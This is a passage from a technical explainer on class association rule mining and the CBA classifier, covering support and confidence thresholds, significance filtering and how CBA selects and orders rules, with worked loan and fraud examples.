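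In a larger invented example, 500 of 10,000 card payments are fraudulent, a base rate of 5%:

| Rule | Payments that fit | Correct | Confidence | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday, so not fraud | 7,000 | 6,650 | 95% | 1.0 |
| Foreign card at night, so fraud | 400 | 120 | 30% | 6.0 |

Both rules have a support above 1%. A minconf of 50% keeps the useless weekday rule and discards the rule for a group with six times the usual rate of fraud. Discarding that rule makes sense if the goal is to minimize errors. Predicting fraud for all 400 payments in the group would catch 120 frauds but raise 280 false alarms, which is 160 more errors than predicting "not fraud" for them. A bank deciding which payments to check by hand would still want the rule.

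Base rates also explain why a minconf of 50% can exclude informative rules when there are many classes. If the classes are 26 equally common letters, each has a base rate of 3.8%. A rule that predicts a letter with 40% confidence then has a lift of more than 10, but it falls below the threshold.

Lift cannot replace minsup. If a rule matches only one payment and that payment happens to be fraudulent, the rule has a lift of 20, the highest possible for fraud in this table. A user needs a significance test to judge whether a high lift could be a coincidence.

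### Separate thresholds for rare items and classes

With a single minsup, a user who wants rules about rare items has to set it so low that every combination of common items also gets in. Liu, Hsu and Ma (1999) call this the rare item problem in *Mining Association Rules with Multiple Minimum Supports*. A year after introducing CBA, they proposed giving each item its own minsup and requiring a rule to meet only the lowest minsup among its items. In their example, bread has a minsup of 2%, clothes 0.2% and shoes 0.1%. A rule linking clothes and bread with a support of 0.15% fails, while a rule linking clothes and shoes with the same support passes.

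This change breaks the shortcut Apriori relies on, because a longer itemset can now be frequent when a shorter one is not. Suppose two items have minsups of 10% and 20% and occur together in 9% of cases. The pair fails, but adding a third item with a minsup of 5% may produce a triple that passes. The modified algorithm, MSapriori, therefore sorts the items from lowest to highest minsup and extends an itemset only with items later in this order. The first item then sets the itemset's threshold, which stays the same as the itemset grows.

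To avoid choosing hundreds of thresholds by hand, Liu, Hsu and Ma set each item's minsup to a fixed fraction of its frequency, but never below a floor. With a fraction of one quarter and a floor of 1%, an item that occurs in 40% of cases has a minsup of 10%, and an item that occurs in 3% has a minsup of 1%. On a confidential dataset with 700 cases, these settings produced 8.5% as many frequent itemsets as a single minsup of 1%. The reduction was much smaller on synthetic shopping baskets, whose items had similar frequencies. The main evidence that nothing important was missing is that the user was happy with the result.

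Each class can also have its own threshold. *Improving an Association Rule Based Classifier* (Liu, Ma and Wong, 2000) presents a successor to CBA for data with classes of unequal size. According to Thabtah, this successor multiplies the overall minsup by each class's share of the cases. In the example of 10,000 payments, with an overall minsup of 1%, a rule for fraud then needs only 5 correct cases instead of 100, and a rule for "not fraud" needs 95. The lower threshold lets through rules for fraud, but some of them may rest on only five payments.

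On 34 datasets, the successor had a lower average error than CBA. Its error was lower on 19, higher on 13 and equal on two, a split that could easily be chance. Thabtah also describes a method that mines in rounds and lowers the threshold for any class that still has few rules. In *Building an associative classifier with multiple minimum supports*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2016) combined item and class thresholds, so that a rule has to meet the lowest threshold among its items and its class. They reported higher accuracy than conventional CBA methods on six datasets, especially where some items were rare.

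### Limiting the number or length of rules

In *top-k mining*, the user sets the number of rules, k, instead of a minsup. The miner keeps the k best rules found so far and uses the support of the weakest one as the minsup, which rises during the search. This fixes the length of the list, but ranking by support favours short, common rules. In the loan table, the six rules with the most support are the six with one condition, and none of them is always right. Kliegr and Kuchař note that several newer rule learners, including the decision sets of Lakkaraju and colleagues, use a simpler procedure that raises minsup in steps of 5% until it reaches the desired number of itemsets.

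A cap on the number of conditions per rule also prevents most of the growth. Of the 3.5 billion itemsets possible with 20 two-valued attributes, only 9,920 have three items or fewer. Short rules are also easier to read. However, a cap excludes longer patterns even if they are common and reliable. In the tic-tac-toe data, the class depends on whether one player has three in a row, which a rule with only two conditions cannot describe. Without such a cap, CBA classified these positions without error using eight rules, the same as the number of winning lines on the board.

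### Automatic tuning

A program can also search for good thresholds. Coenen, Leng and Zhang used hill climbing, which starts from one pair of support and confidence values, tests the eight neighbouring pairs on a grid, moves to the best one and repeats. When no neighbour is better, it reduces the step size. On their 18 datasets, this raised TFPC's average accuracy from 80.7% to 85.1% but increased the average running time from 30 to 1,379 seconds. Tuning on a single split of the data took 147 seconds in total and reached 83.1%. As in Coenen and Leng's test, the search used data that also served to measure accuracy, so both gains are somewhat overstated.

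Kliegr and Kuchař compared two tuners for CBA against fixed settings of 1% minsup and 50% minconf, without using the test data for tuning. One tuner uses *simulated annealing*. It changes minsup, minconf or the maximum rule length at random and checks the resulting classifier on part of the training data. It sometimes accepts a worse setting to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum.

The other tuner never measures accuracy. It adjusts the settings until the miner returns 60,000 rules:

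- it starts at 1%, 50% and a maximum length of three, and allows two seconds for each mining run;
- if a run takes too long, it shortens the rules;
- if there are too few rules, it allows longer ones, but if it has already had to shorten them, it also raises minsup by five points;
- when it can't usefully lengthen the rules any further, it lowers minconf by five points.

It stops early if it runs out of time or options. The target comes from Liu and colleagues, who found that CBA's accuracy began to level off at a limit of 60,000 candidate rules. That limit included candidates that failed a threshold, so a target of 60,000 finished rules is harder to reach.

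The rule-count tuner did not finish on one of the 22 datasets, letter recognition. These are the averages for the other 21:

| Method | Accuracy | Rules in the classifier | Conditions per rule | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1% and 50% | 77.1% | 50 | 1.8 | 0.7 s |
| Simulated annealing | 79.1% | 44 | 1.9 | 26 s |
| Target of 60,000 rules | 81.6% | 60 | 2.7 | 87 s |

Three datasets (autos, glass and vowel) account for most of the rule-count tuner's advantage over the fixed settings. On the other 18, its average advantage was 0.7 points. On Spambase, the tuner's accuracy was 85.1%, compared with 92.9% for the fixed settings, and its classifier had seven or eight rules instead of 285. The fixed settings limited rules to a maximum length of three, so some of the tuner's advantage may come from longer rules rather than better thresholds. Kliegr and Kuchař did not test whether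 the differences were statistically significant. They concluded that the fixed settings work well on many datasets but have "abysmal results on others".

### Settings in current software

Programs that implement CBA handle the thresholds differently. Hahsler and colleagues compare three packages for R, a programming language for statistics. The package arc adjusts the thresholds to reach a target number of rules, rCBA tunes them with simulated annealing, and arulesCBA has no automatic tuning. The arulesCBA example for the iris data, a table of 150 flowers, sets minsup to 5% and minconf to 90%.

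EasyMiner's *easy association rule mining, classification and anomaly detection*, a page about a tool that uses rCBA, gives CBA's default settings as a minimum support of 1%, a minimum confidence of 50% and at most 80,000 rules. With automatic tuning, the limits are 50,000 rules and a rule length of five. SPMF's guide *Mining Frequent Itemsets with Multiple Support Thresholds Using the MSApriori Algorithm* describes MSapriori, an algorithm in this data-mining library that lets users set a separate minimum support for each item. PyAerial, a rule miner for Python, lets users cap the number of conditions in a rule. Its *Parameter Tuning Guide* also lists filters for minimum support and confidence, but these are applied after mining, so they shorten the list of rules without speeding up the search.

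The settings can change the model considerably. On the same 120 flowers, arc produced seven rules and a default when it tuned the settings automatically, but only two rules and a default with a minsup of 5% and a minconf of 90%. Hahsler and colleagues had to vary minsup across eight datasets to get a manageable number of rules. The iris data gave 119 rules at a minsup of 1%, while Ionosphere still gave 16,321 at 40%.

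## How can redundant and chance rules be removed?

A support or confidence threshold applies to each rule separately, so the rules that pass can still repeat one another, and some hold only by coincidence. Other methods remove such rules by comparing rules with one another or testing them statistically, and some methods avoid generating most of these rules.

### Closed and maximal itemsets

A frequent itemset is *closed* if adding any item lowers its support, and *maximal* if adding any item makes it infrequent. Every maximal itemset is therefore also closed.

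Suppose a shop has recorded two purchases, one with items 1 to 100 and the other with items 1 to 50. At a minimum count of 1, every combination of the 100 items is frequent, giving 2^100 − 1 (about 10^30) itemsets. Only two are closed: items 1 to 50, which occur together twice, and items 1 to 100, which occur together once. Only the set of 100 items is maximal.

A list of closed itemsets preserves the support of every itemset, because an itemset occurs exactly as often as the most common closed itemset that contains it. Items 3 and 7 are in both closed itemsets, so they occur together twice, while items 3 and 70 are only in the longer one, so they occur together once. The maximal itemset shows that both pairs are frequent, but not how often they occur. A program that starts from maximal itemsets therefore has to read the data again to calculate any rule's confidence.

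Closed itemsets are awkward as rule conditions because they are the longest descriptions of the cases they match. For example, item 70 alone identifies the same purchase as all 100 items together. Hämäläinen and Webb (2017), in *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery*, note that rules built from closed itemsets can contain superfluous conditions. *Minimal generators*, which are itemsets that match more cases if any item is left out, avoid this problem.

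Closed itemsets save space only when items occur together without exception, so a few errors in the data can undo the saving. For example, a dataset of 100 identical rows with 20 items each has a single closed itemset. If item 1 is deleted from the first row, item 2 from the second, and so on up to item 20, only 1% of the entries change, but each item is now missing from a different row. Adding an item to any itemset then lowers its support, so all 1,048,575 itemsets are closed. At a minsup of 80%, there is still only one maximal itemset.

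Keeping only closed itemsets may not remove any, even when the data contain no errors. In the ten loan cases, every combination of income, debt and job occurs, so adding an item to an itemset always excludes at least one case, and all 26 itemsets are closed.

Bayardo's miner dropped any itemset with the same support as one of its subsets. Bayardo also proposed a version for near-equal supports, but did not implement it. If adding a condition excludes at most three cases, it can't change a rule's confidence much. If a rule is right in 40 of 100 cases, the added condition could raise its confidence to at most 40/97, or 41%, so with a minimum confidence of 50% the miner could skip the longer rule without counting it.

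### Rules that add nothing to a shorter rule

*Discovering significant rules* (Webb, 2006) uses a medical example to show how a condition can be useless. Adding "female" to the rule "if pregnant, then oedema" (swelling) produces a *redundant* rule, because it still matches the same patients. Adding "is a data miner" instead produces an *unproductive* rule. This condition does exclude patients, but it has nothing to do with oedema, so the true confidence stays the same. One good rule can lead to a huge number of unproductive ones, because a mining algorithm can add any combination of unrelated conditions to it.

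A simple filter keeps a rule only if its confidence is higher than that of every shorter rule that predicts the same class using only some of its conditions. With a minsup of 10% and a minconf of 60%, the loan table gives 20 rules. The six rules with one condition have a confidence of 80%, compared with a base rate of 50%, and the six with two conditions reach 100%. The eight rules with three conditions also have a confidence of 100%, but each contains a two-condition rule with the same class and confidence. The filter deletes these eight and leaves 12, which still cover every case the deleted rules matched.

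Bayardo's miner went further and, like the TFPC algorithm, stopped extending a rule once it reached minconf. On the Vote data, this left 152 rules at a minconf of 90%, which together applied to 99.5% of the cases. At a minconf of 100%, fewer short rules qualified, so the miner extended more of them and ended with 378 rules.

Comparing confidences does not remove rules whose improvement is due to chance. In an invented example by Hämäläinen and Webb, 80.0% of patients who do sports have no heart disease, compared with 80.8% of women who do sports. The filter keeps the longer rule even though the difference is probably a coincidence. Webb estimates that almost half of all unproductive rules could pass the filter, because chance raises confidence about as often as it lowers it. A user can require a larger improvement, but that also removes rules with small, real improvements.

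### Rules that hold by chance

In the example of 10,000 card payments, 5% are fraudulent, so a rule that matches only one payment has a 5% chance of matching a fraudulent one by luck. This is the rule's *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as strong if the conditions had no connection with the class. Researchers conventionally accept a p-value of 5% or less, so they would accept this rule even though it matches only one payment.

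A miner tests so many rules that a 5% risk of accepting each worthless one lets many through. Hämäläinen and Webb point out that about 5,000 of 100,000 worthless patterns should pass at this level. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the risk of accepting even one false rule at or below 5%. For 100,000 tests, the threshold is one in two million. A fraud rule that is right about all four payments it matches has a p-value of about six in a million and fails. With five out of five, the p-value is about three in ten million, so the rule passes.

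Webb tried this on 100 random datasets. Each had 10,000 rows and 100 variables with values set as if by coin toss, so every rule was false. The miner could return up to 1,000 rules per dataset. It returned all 1,000 every time, even when each rule had to pass an uncorrected test at the 5% level, but returned none when the correction was applied.

The correction must count every rule the search could have returned, not just those that reach minsup. In one of the random datasets, only 12 rules had support above 26%. A correction for 12 tests would have accepted two of them, although both were coincidences. These two rules were among the 12 partly because chance had raised their support.

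Such a large correction also rejects real rules. One alternative is *holdout evaluation*, in which a program mines one half of the data and tests the rules it finds on the other half. The correction then counts only those rules, but each step has less data to work with. Webb compared the methods on ten real datasets, allowing any single item in the "then" part and up to five conditions. Webb chose each minsup so that fewer than 10,000 non-redundant rules had a confidence of at least 75%. These six datasets show the range:

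| Dataset | Non-redundant rules | Better than every shorter rule | Significant at 5% | Significant after correction | Passed holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 9,070 | 1,750 | 1,662 | 1,317 | 1,351 |
| Letter recognition | 9,950 | 4,455 | 2,981 | 975 | 1,005 |
| Gene sequences | 9,463 | 5,465 | 2,251 | 75 | 148 |
| Supermarket baskets | 9,887 | 8,199 | 3,315 | 51 | 101 |
| Insurance customers | 9,384 | 392 | 280 | 22 | 46 |
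| Forest cover | 9,988 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the mushroom and insurance data, most rules fail because a shorter rule is at least as good. In the supermarket data, most rules pass this comparison but fail the corrected test. With 16,470 products there are about 10^23 possible rules, so the test's threshold is extremely strict. The forest data use 40 yes-or-no columns for soil type, and only one can be "yes" in any row. A rule such as "not soil type 1, so not soil type 2" has high support and confidence, but its lift is below 1. Webb did not build classifiers from the surviving rules, so it is unclear whether the removed rules would have helped with prediction.

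Webb (2008), in *Layered Critical Values*, found more real patterns by using different thresholds for different parts of the search. One version divides the 5% risk equally among the rule lengths. With 20 two-valued attributes, there are 40 antecedents with one condition, 760 with two and 9,120 with three. For rules about one class, the ordinary correction gives every rule a threshold of 0.05 / 9,920, or about 0.000005. The layered version gives one-condition rules a threshold of 0.05 / (3 × 40), which is about 80 times less strict than the ordinary one. Its threshold for three-condition rules is nearly three times stricter than the ordinary one.

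A program can also leave out rules that could never pass the significance test. With a threshold of one in two million, a fraud rule that matches only four payments fails even if it is always right. Because it can't become a false discovery, the correction doesn't need to count it. Hämäläinen and Webb describe an algorithm called LAMP that uses this idea. In effect, it derives a minimum antecedent support from the statistics, so the user doesn't have to choose one.

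*Alice and the Caterpillar* (2025) argues that the Bonferroni correction misses too many real patterns to be useful in data mining and that resampling methods do better. For class association rules, a program can shuffle the class labels among the cases, which breaks any connection between conditions and classes. It then records the lowest p-value of any rule and repeats the process many times. The new threshold is set so that the lowest p-value falls below it in only 5% of the shuffled tables. This threshold is less strict than Bonferroni's when many rules overlap, because overlapping rules tend to succeed or fail together. According to *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026), shuffling is the most powerful correction for association rules but also requires the most computation.

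A statistically significant rule may still be of no use. *From Third-Party to First-Party* (2026), a study of web tracking, used FP-Growth to find 456 itemsets in web requests. Of these, 435 passed a significance test for association with whether a request was used for tracking. If all 456 were coincidences, about 23 would be expected to pass at the 5% level, so most of the associations are probably real. But 214 of the itemsets were more common in ordinary requests, and the researchers dropped them because they wanted rules for detecting tracking.

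### Mining only patterns that separate the classes

All these filters discard rules after a miner has generated them. *CorClass* (Zimmermann and De Raedt, 2004) instead searches directly for the k rules most strongly associated with the classes. One of its measures of association is *information gain*, the reduction in uncertainty about a case's class from knowing whether the case satisfies the antecedent. With two equally common classes, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit.

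Like confidence, information gain can rise when an item is added, so a mining algorithm can't stop extending an antecedent just because its score is low. In Hämäläinen and Webb's example, stress alone makes no difference to the rate of heart disease, but 38.5% of women with stress have heart disease, compared with 30% of all patients.

A miner can, however, calculate the highest score that any longer version of a rule could reach. A longer antecedent matches only some of the same cases, and its score is highest if it keeps every case of one class and excludes all the others. In the loan table, "income = high" has a gain of 0.28 bits. An ideal extension would match only the four applicants who repaid, for a gain of 0.61 bits, so longer versions are worth trying. "Income = high, debt = high" matches one applicant who repaid and one who did not. An ideal extension would match only one of them,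 for a gain of 0.11 bits. If the user wants only the best rule and the miner has already found "income = high, debt = low", with a gain of 0.40 bits, it can skip all extensions of "income = high, debt = high". This method is called *branch and bound*.

CorClass returned up to 1,000 rules per dataset and finished every run in under 30 seconds. Using information gain and an ordered list, it was more accurate than CBA on three of eight small datasets and less accurate on five. On tic-tac-toe its accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 99.1% for CBA. Each winning line occurs in few positions, so the rules that identify a win get low scores.

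DDPMine, by Cheng and colleagues, combines branch and bound with FP-Growth. It finds the pattern with the highest information gain, removes the training cases that match it, and repeats on the rest until no cases remain. If each pattern must match at least 20% of the remaining cases, the search takes at most 41 rounds on the 8,124 mushrooms. On eight datasets, a classifier that used these patterns as inputs averaged 92.5% accuracy, the same as with patterns from a method that first mined all frequent patterns and then filtered them. Because both methods pass their patterns to another classifier, the final model is not a short list of rules.

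Cheng and colleagues also describe a search tree by Fan and others that mines a separate set of patterns at each branch. It splits the cases by the best pattern and then repeats the process on each part. In a branch with only ten of 10,000 cases, a minsup of 20% means two cases, or 0.02% of the whole table. The tree can therefore use rare patterns without listing every pattern that is equally rare:

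| Dataset | Frequent patterns at the same overall minsup | Patterns from the search tree (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 4,818,391 | 15.4 |
| Hypo | 423,439 | 14.8 |
| Adult | 252,809 | 1,039.2 |
| Sonar | 95,507 | 7.4 |

A user could also filter antecedents by information gain before giving them to CORELS. But the filter might remove useful ones, since an antecedent that separates the classes poorly in the whole table may separate them well among the cases that earlier rules don't cover.

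### Choosing patterns by description length

Krimp, an algorithm from Utrecht University, selects the itemsets that together give the shortest description of the data. It goes through a list of frequent itemsets and keeps one only if using it as an abbreviation shortens the description by more than the length of its definition.

The table of 100 rows with 20 deleted entries shows the principle. Written out in full, it contains 1,980 items. If one symbol stands for the complete set of 20 items, defining it takes 20 items, the 80 intact rows take one symbol each, and the other 20 rows still take 19 items each. The total falls to 480. Adding a symbol for items 1 to 10 and another for items 11 to 20 reduces it to 320, because each damaged row still has one intact half. These three itemsets describe most of the structure in a table with over a million closed itemsets. (Krimp measures length in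 bits and gives common itemsets shorter codes, but the trade-off is the same.)

For classification, Krimp builds a separate set of abbreviations for each class and assigns a new case to the class whose abbreviations describe it most briefly. This produces few patterns, but they are not if-then rules. Krimp also chooses its patterns from a list of frequent itemsets, which must still be mined first, so it gives people less to read but doesn't make the mining easier.

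## How does CBA turn thousands of rules into one classifier?

CBA runs two programs in sequence. A rule generator mines the class association rules that reach minsup and minconf, and a classifier builder selects some of them and puts them in order. On the ten loan cases, with a minsup of 20% and a minconf of 60%, the generator finds 14 rules and the builder keeps five. On the 26 datasets that Liu and colleagues used in 1998, the generator found an average of 35,140 rules and the builder kept an average of 69.

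### Cutting numbers into intervals

The generator works on categories, so CBA first divides every numeric attribute into intervals. Liu and colleagues used a method by Fayyad and Irani that takes the classes into account. It compares an attribute's possible cut points, chooses the one with the highest information gain, and repeats the search within each part. A stopping rule determines the number of intervals, so the user does not have to choose it. In an example by Hahsler and colleagues, the method cuts the petal widths of 120 iris flowers at 0.75 and 1.75 cm, which produces three items.

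The stopping rule requires a larger gain when there are few cases. Suppose four of the five applicants above a certain income repaid, but only one of the five below it did. A cut at that income gains 0.28 bits. With these ten cases the stopping rule requires 0.69 bits, so the method would leave income as a single interval and no rule could use it. With 100 applicants in the same proportions, the required gain is only 0.10 bits, so the method would make the cut.

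CBA cannot move a boundary once it starts mining, even if a slightly different one would make a particular rule more accurate. *QCBA* (Kliegr, 2017) describes a program that goes back to the original numbers and adjusts the boundaries after CBA has finished.

### Mining rules with two counts

The rule generator is a version of Apriori in which every candidate is an antecedent paired with a class. For each candidate, it counts the cases that satisfy the antecedent and those that also have the class, so it can compute the confidence without reading the data again. Adding a condition cannot raise either count, so Apriori's method of skipping longer candidates still works.

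In the loan table, the first pass counts 12 candidates, one for each combination of the six items and two classes. Each item occurs four times with one class and once with the other. With a minimum count of 2, six candidates are frequent: high income, low debt and a steady job with "yes", and their opposites with "no". The generator combines only candidates that have the same class, so the next pass has six candidates with two conditions each, and each occurs three times. The last pass has two candidates with three conditions, and both occur twice. That makes 14 frequent candidates, and all of them become rules because their confidence is at least 80%. The generator has counted 20 candidates in total, while ordinary Apriori counted 29 itemsets in the same table.

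When an antecedent is frequent with more than one class, the generator keeps only the rule with the highest confidence and chooses at random if there is a tie. This makes little difference when minconf is 50% or more, because two classes cannot both have a confidence above 50%. It matters when the table has many classes and minconf is low. For example, if an antecedent in letter-recognition data predicts "O" with 40% confidence and "Q" with 35%, the generator keeps only the rule for "O".

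CBA's original definition of support counts only cases that have the rule's class, but current software does not always follow it. According to the R Documentation page *CBA*, the CBA function in the arulesCBA package applies minsup to the antecedent alone, so the same threshold can let more rules through.

### Pruning by pessimistic error

The generator can optionally delete rules whose extra conditions rest on too little evidence, using a test from the decision-tree program C4.5. A rule that is right in two cases out of two has an error rate of 0% on the training data, but two cases are too few to expect it to be right every time. C4.5 therefore replaces the observed error rate with a higher one, the *pessimistic error rate*, which depends on the number of cases.

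Wu, Kumar and colleagues (2007), in *Top 10 algorithms in data mining*, describe the calculation as the upper limit of a binomial probability, with a default confidence level of 25%. (This level has nothing to do with the confidence of a rule.) If a rule covers N cases and gets E of them wrong, its pessimistic error rate is the value of p that solves

P(X ≤ E) = 0.25,

where X is the number of errors in N independent trials, each with a probability p of going wrong. In other words, if the rule's true error rate were p, there would be only a 25% chance of seeing as few errors as E. When E is zero, the equation becomes (1 − p)^N = 0.25, so p = 1 − 0.25^(1/N).

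| Errors and cases | Observed error rate | Pessimistic error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 0% | 50.0% |
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 37.0% |
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 45.4% |
| 20 of 100 | 20% | about 23% |

CBA deletes a rule if its pessimistic error rate is higher than that of the same rule with one condition removed. In the loan table, the rules with one condition make one error in five cases, which gives a pessimistic error rate of 45.4%. The rules with two conditions make no errors in three cases, and CBA keeps them because their rate is lower, at 37.0%. The two rules with three conditions make no errors in two cases, but CBA deletes them because their rate rises to 50.0%. This leaves 12 rules.

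With this test, CBA can delete a rule even if it has higher confidence than its shorter version. If adding a condition to "income high, so repaid" left only two applicants, both of whom had repaid, confidence would rise from 80% to 100%. But the pessimistic error rate would also rise, from 45.4% to 50.0%, so CBA would delete the longer rule.

The result depends on a statistical convention that is hard to justify. Esposito, Malerba and Semeraro (1997), in *A Comparative Analysis of Methods for Pruning Decision Trees*, note that the formula treats the cases in a leaf of a tree as a random sample, although the program built the tree to fit those cases. They find the assumption that errors follow a binomial distribution even more questionable. Both objections also apply to CBA, which picks its rules from thousands of candidates because they do well on the training data. An older correction by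 Quinlan, the designer of C4.5, adds half an error to the count. Under that formula, no errors in two cases becomes 25% and one error in five becomes 30%, so the longer rule in the last example would survive. The pessimistic error rate is safer to treat as a penalty for small samples than as an estimate of how often a rule will fail.

### Selecting and ordering the rules

The classifier builder ranks all the rules by confidence. If two rules have the same confidence, the one with the higher rule support comes first. If they are still tied, the one that the generator found earlier comes first. Hahsler and colleagues note that this last criterion favours short rules, because Apriori finds them before long ones.

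The builder then works down the ranking. For each rule, it does the following:

- find the remaining training cases that satisfy the antecedent;
- if the rule is wrong about all of them, or if there are none, skip the rule;
- otherwise, add the rule to the list and remove every case it covers, including those it gets wrong;
- choose the most common class among the cases that are left as a provisional default;
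- record the total number of errors, which is the errors of all the rules added so far plus those the default would make on the cases that are left.

CBA stops when it runs out of cases or rules. It then finds the lowest error total it recorded, cuts the list after the first rule that reached that total, and adds the default class recorded with that rule.

Removing cases shortens the list most. Each rule on the list must correctly classify at least one training case that no earlier rule covered, so the list can never have more rules than there are training cases, however many the generator finds. The final cut has a much smaller effect. In Kliegr's experiments on 22 datasets, it reduced the average length of CBA's lists from 91.9 rules to 84.3.

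The builder calculates confidence once, on all the training data, and does not update it as cases are removed. Many older rule learners instead use a *covering* method, which searches for the best rule, removes the cases that rule covers, and searches again on the rest. Liu and colleagues tried this with their mined rules, and it performed badly. They believed rules chosen on the leftover cases fit those cases too closely.

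But because the ranking is fixed, a rule's confidence may not match its accuracy on the cases that reach it. Suppose a rule that predicts "yes" is right in 80 of 100 cases. If earlier rules have already removed 75 of those 80, the rule is right in only five of the 25 cases that remain. The builder still adds it, because one correct case is enough. If the provisional default was "no", the total number of errors rises by 15. The rule still stays in the final classifier if later rules bring the total down to a new minimum.

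### The ten loan cases

At a minsup of 20% and a minconf of 60%, the six rules with two conditions tie at the top of the ranking, each with a confidence of 100% and a support of 30%. This example breaks the tie by the order of the table's columns, so rules about income and debt come first, then income and job, then debt and job. Within each pair, the "yes" rule comes before the "no" rule.

| Rule added | Cases removed | Cases left | Default | Total errors |
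|---|---|---|---|---|
| income high, debt low: yes | 1, 2, 3 | 2 yes, 5 no | no | 2 |
| income low, debt high: no | 8, 9, 10 | 2 yes, 2 no | either | 2 |
| income high, job steady: yes | 4 | 1 yes, 2 no | no | 1 |
| income low, job casual: no | 7 | 1 yes, 1 no | either | 1 |
| debt low, job steady: yes | 6 | 1 no | no | 0 |
| debt high, job casual: no | 5 | none | none | 0 |

After six rules there are no cases left, so the builder never looks at the other eight. The total first reaches zero at the fifth rule. The builder therefore drops the sixth and lets the default classify case 5. This is the finished classifier:

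- if income is high and debt is low, predict yes;
- otherwise, if income is low and debt is high, predict no;
- otherwise, if income is high and the job is steady, predict yes;
- otherwise, if income is low and the job is casual, predict no;
- otherwise, if debt is low and the job is steady, predict yes;
- otherwise, predict no.

The list makes no errors on the training data. A rule's mined statistics can overstate its contribution to the list. The rule for high income and a steady job has a support of 30%, or three cases, but it captures only case 4 because the first rule already covers the other two.

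Lowering minsup to 10% would make the generator pass on 20 rules instead of 14, and raising it to 30% would reduce the number to 12, but the classifier would stay the same. The extra rules at 10% all have three conditions and a support of 20% or less, so they rank below the six rules that already cover every case. Pessimistic pruning doesn't change the classifier either, because it deletes only rules with three conditions.

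At a minsup of 40%, only the six rules with one condition remain, all with a confidence of 80%. The builder starts with "income high, so repaid", which removes cases 1 to 5 and gets case 5 wrong. Four of the other five applicants did not repay, so the default is "no", which is wrong for case 6 and brings the total to two errors. Adding the next rule, "income low, so not repaid", covers the remaining cases but does not reduce the total, so the builder cuts the list after the first rule. This leaves "if income is high, predict yes; otherwise, predict no".

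### Rules that the list does not need

In the longer classifier, the two rules that predict "no" are superfluous. Suppose we delete the one about low income and high debt, which captures cases 8, 9 and 10. These applicants do not satisfy any of the rules that predict "yes", because each of those rules requires a high income, a low debt or both. They therefore end up with the default, which is also "no". The same is true of case 7 if we delete the rule about low income and casual work: two of the "yes" rules require a high income, and the other requires a steady job. The shorter list has three rules:

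- if income is high and debt is low, predict yes;
- otherwise, if income is high and the job is steady, predict yes;
- otherwise, if debt is low and the job is steady, predict yes;
- otherwise, predict no.

The shorter list gives the same prediction as the longer one for every possible combination of income, debt and job, so the two extra rules would not help with new applicants either.

CBA keeps these rules because it selects rules greedily, one at a time. When it reaches the rule for low income and high debt, three of the remaining cases satisfy the rule, and the rule classifies all three correctly, so CBA adds it. CBA does not check whether the default would also have classified those cases correctly, even though adding the rule leaves the total number of errors at two. It also never reconsiders a rule it has added, and the final cut can only remove rules from the end of the list.

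The order of tied rules also affects how many rules CBA keeps. If all three "yes" rules had come first, the recorded errors would have been 2, 1 and 0, and the cut would have left the three-rule list. In this example, the tie-break adds two rules to the classifier even though it doesn't reflect how good the rules are. CORELS avoids this problem by comparing whole lists.

Deleting every rule that leaves the total unchanged would not be safe, because a "no" rule can protect some cases from a broader "yes" rule further down that would misclassify them. Kliegr therefore added a step that takes each rule with the same class as the default and checks the rules between it and the default. One version deletes the rule if no training case would be misclassified as a result. A stricter version deletes it only if no rule in between that predicts another class could apply to the same combination of values,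 even if no such case occurs in the data. Both versions would remove the two "no" rules from the loan classifier.

Kliegr's program had already adjusted the boundaries of the rules and pruned the lists again. On the 22 datasets, the version based on training cases then shortened the average list from 65.8 to 47.5 rules, so more than a quarter of the rules were unnecessary for the training data. Average accuracy on new data fell from 81% to 80%, which suggests that a few of the deleted rules were useful. The stricter version shortened the average list only to 65.4 rules.

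### The faster version, M2

Liu and colleagues call the procedure above M1. It goes through the remaining cases again for each rule, which is slow if there are thousands of rules and the data are on disk. They therefore designed a second version, M2, which should produce the same classifier but reads the data only slightly more than once.

M2 goes through the cases instead of the rules. For each case, it finds the highest-ranked rule that classifies the case correctly and the highest-ranked rule that misclassifies it. If the correct rule ranks higher, no wrong rule can classify the case first, so M2 keeps the correct rule, though the final step may still remove it. With a minsup of 20%, the correct rule ranks higher for all ten loan cases. In case 5, for example, the highest-ranked correct rule is "debt high, job casual: no", which ranks above the highest-ranked wrong rule, "income high: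 yes".

At a minsup of 40%, the highest-ranked rule that fits case 5 is now "income high: yes", which misclassifies it. The best correct rule, "debt high: no", ranks lower. M2 checks whether the wrong rule is certain to be on the list. It is, because it is the best rule for cases 1 to 4, so M2 assigns case 5 to it and counts an error.

If M2 can't yet determine whether the wrong rule will be on the list, it returns to the case and records every rule that might misclassify it before the correct rule is applied. It resolves these cases at the end, when it goes through the selected rules in order of rank. The rest of the procedure, including the default class and the cut, is the same as in M1.

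In 1998, M1 took an average of 0.39 seconds to build a classifier from the pruned rules, and M2 took 0.18 seconds. But mining the rules took more than six seconds, so M2 reduced the total time by only about 3% when the data fitted in memory. M2's advantage was greater for data on disk.

On modern computers M2 is often slower. Filip and Kliegr, in *Classification based on Associations (CBA)*, tested several programs on a dataset of lymph-node examinations for which Liu and colleagues had found M2 faster. In their own Python program, M1 was at least three times as fast as M2 for every number of rules they tried. M2 was faster only with very few rules and many cases. They attribute M1's speed advantage to its simple operations on whole columns of data, which current software libraries carry out very quickly, whereas M2 needs many nested loops and counters.

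Filip and Kliegr used only one dataset, but Hahsler and colleagues got a similar result on eight. In arulesCBA, M1 took an average of 1.5 seconds, compared with 4.3 for M2. In rCBA, the two versions took about the same time. A user whose data fit in memory therefore has little reason to prefer M2.

### The 1998 experiment

Liu and colleagues tested CBA on 26 public datasets with a minsup of 1% and a minconf of 50%. They compared it with C4.5rules, the part of C4.5 that turns a decision tree into a list of rules. They measured errors by ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests a classifier on each part after building it from the other nine.

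These eight datasets show the range of results. The error rates for CBA are for classifiers built from the pruned rules:

| Dataset | Rules mined | After pruning | In the classifier | CBA error | C4.5rules error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 9,699 | 3,396 | 386 | 20.6% | 21.9% |
| German credit | 69,277 | 4,561 | 172 | 26.5% | 27.7% |
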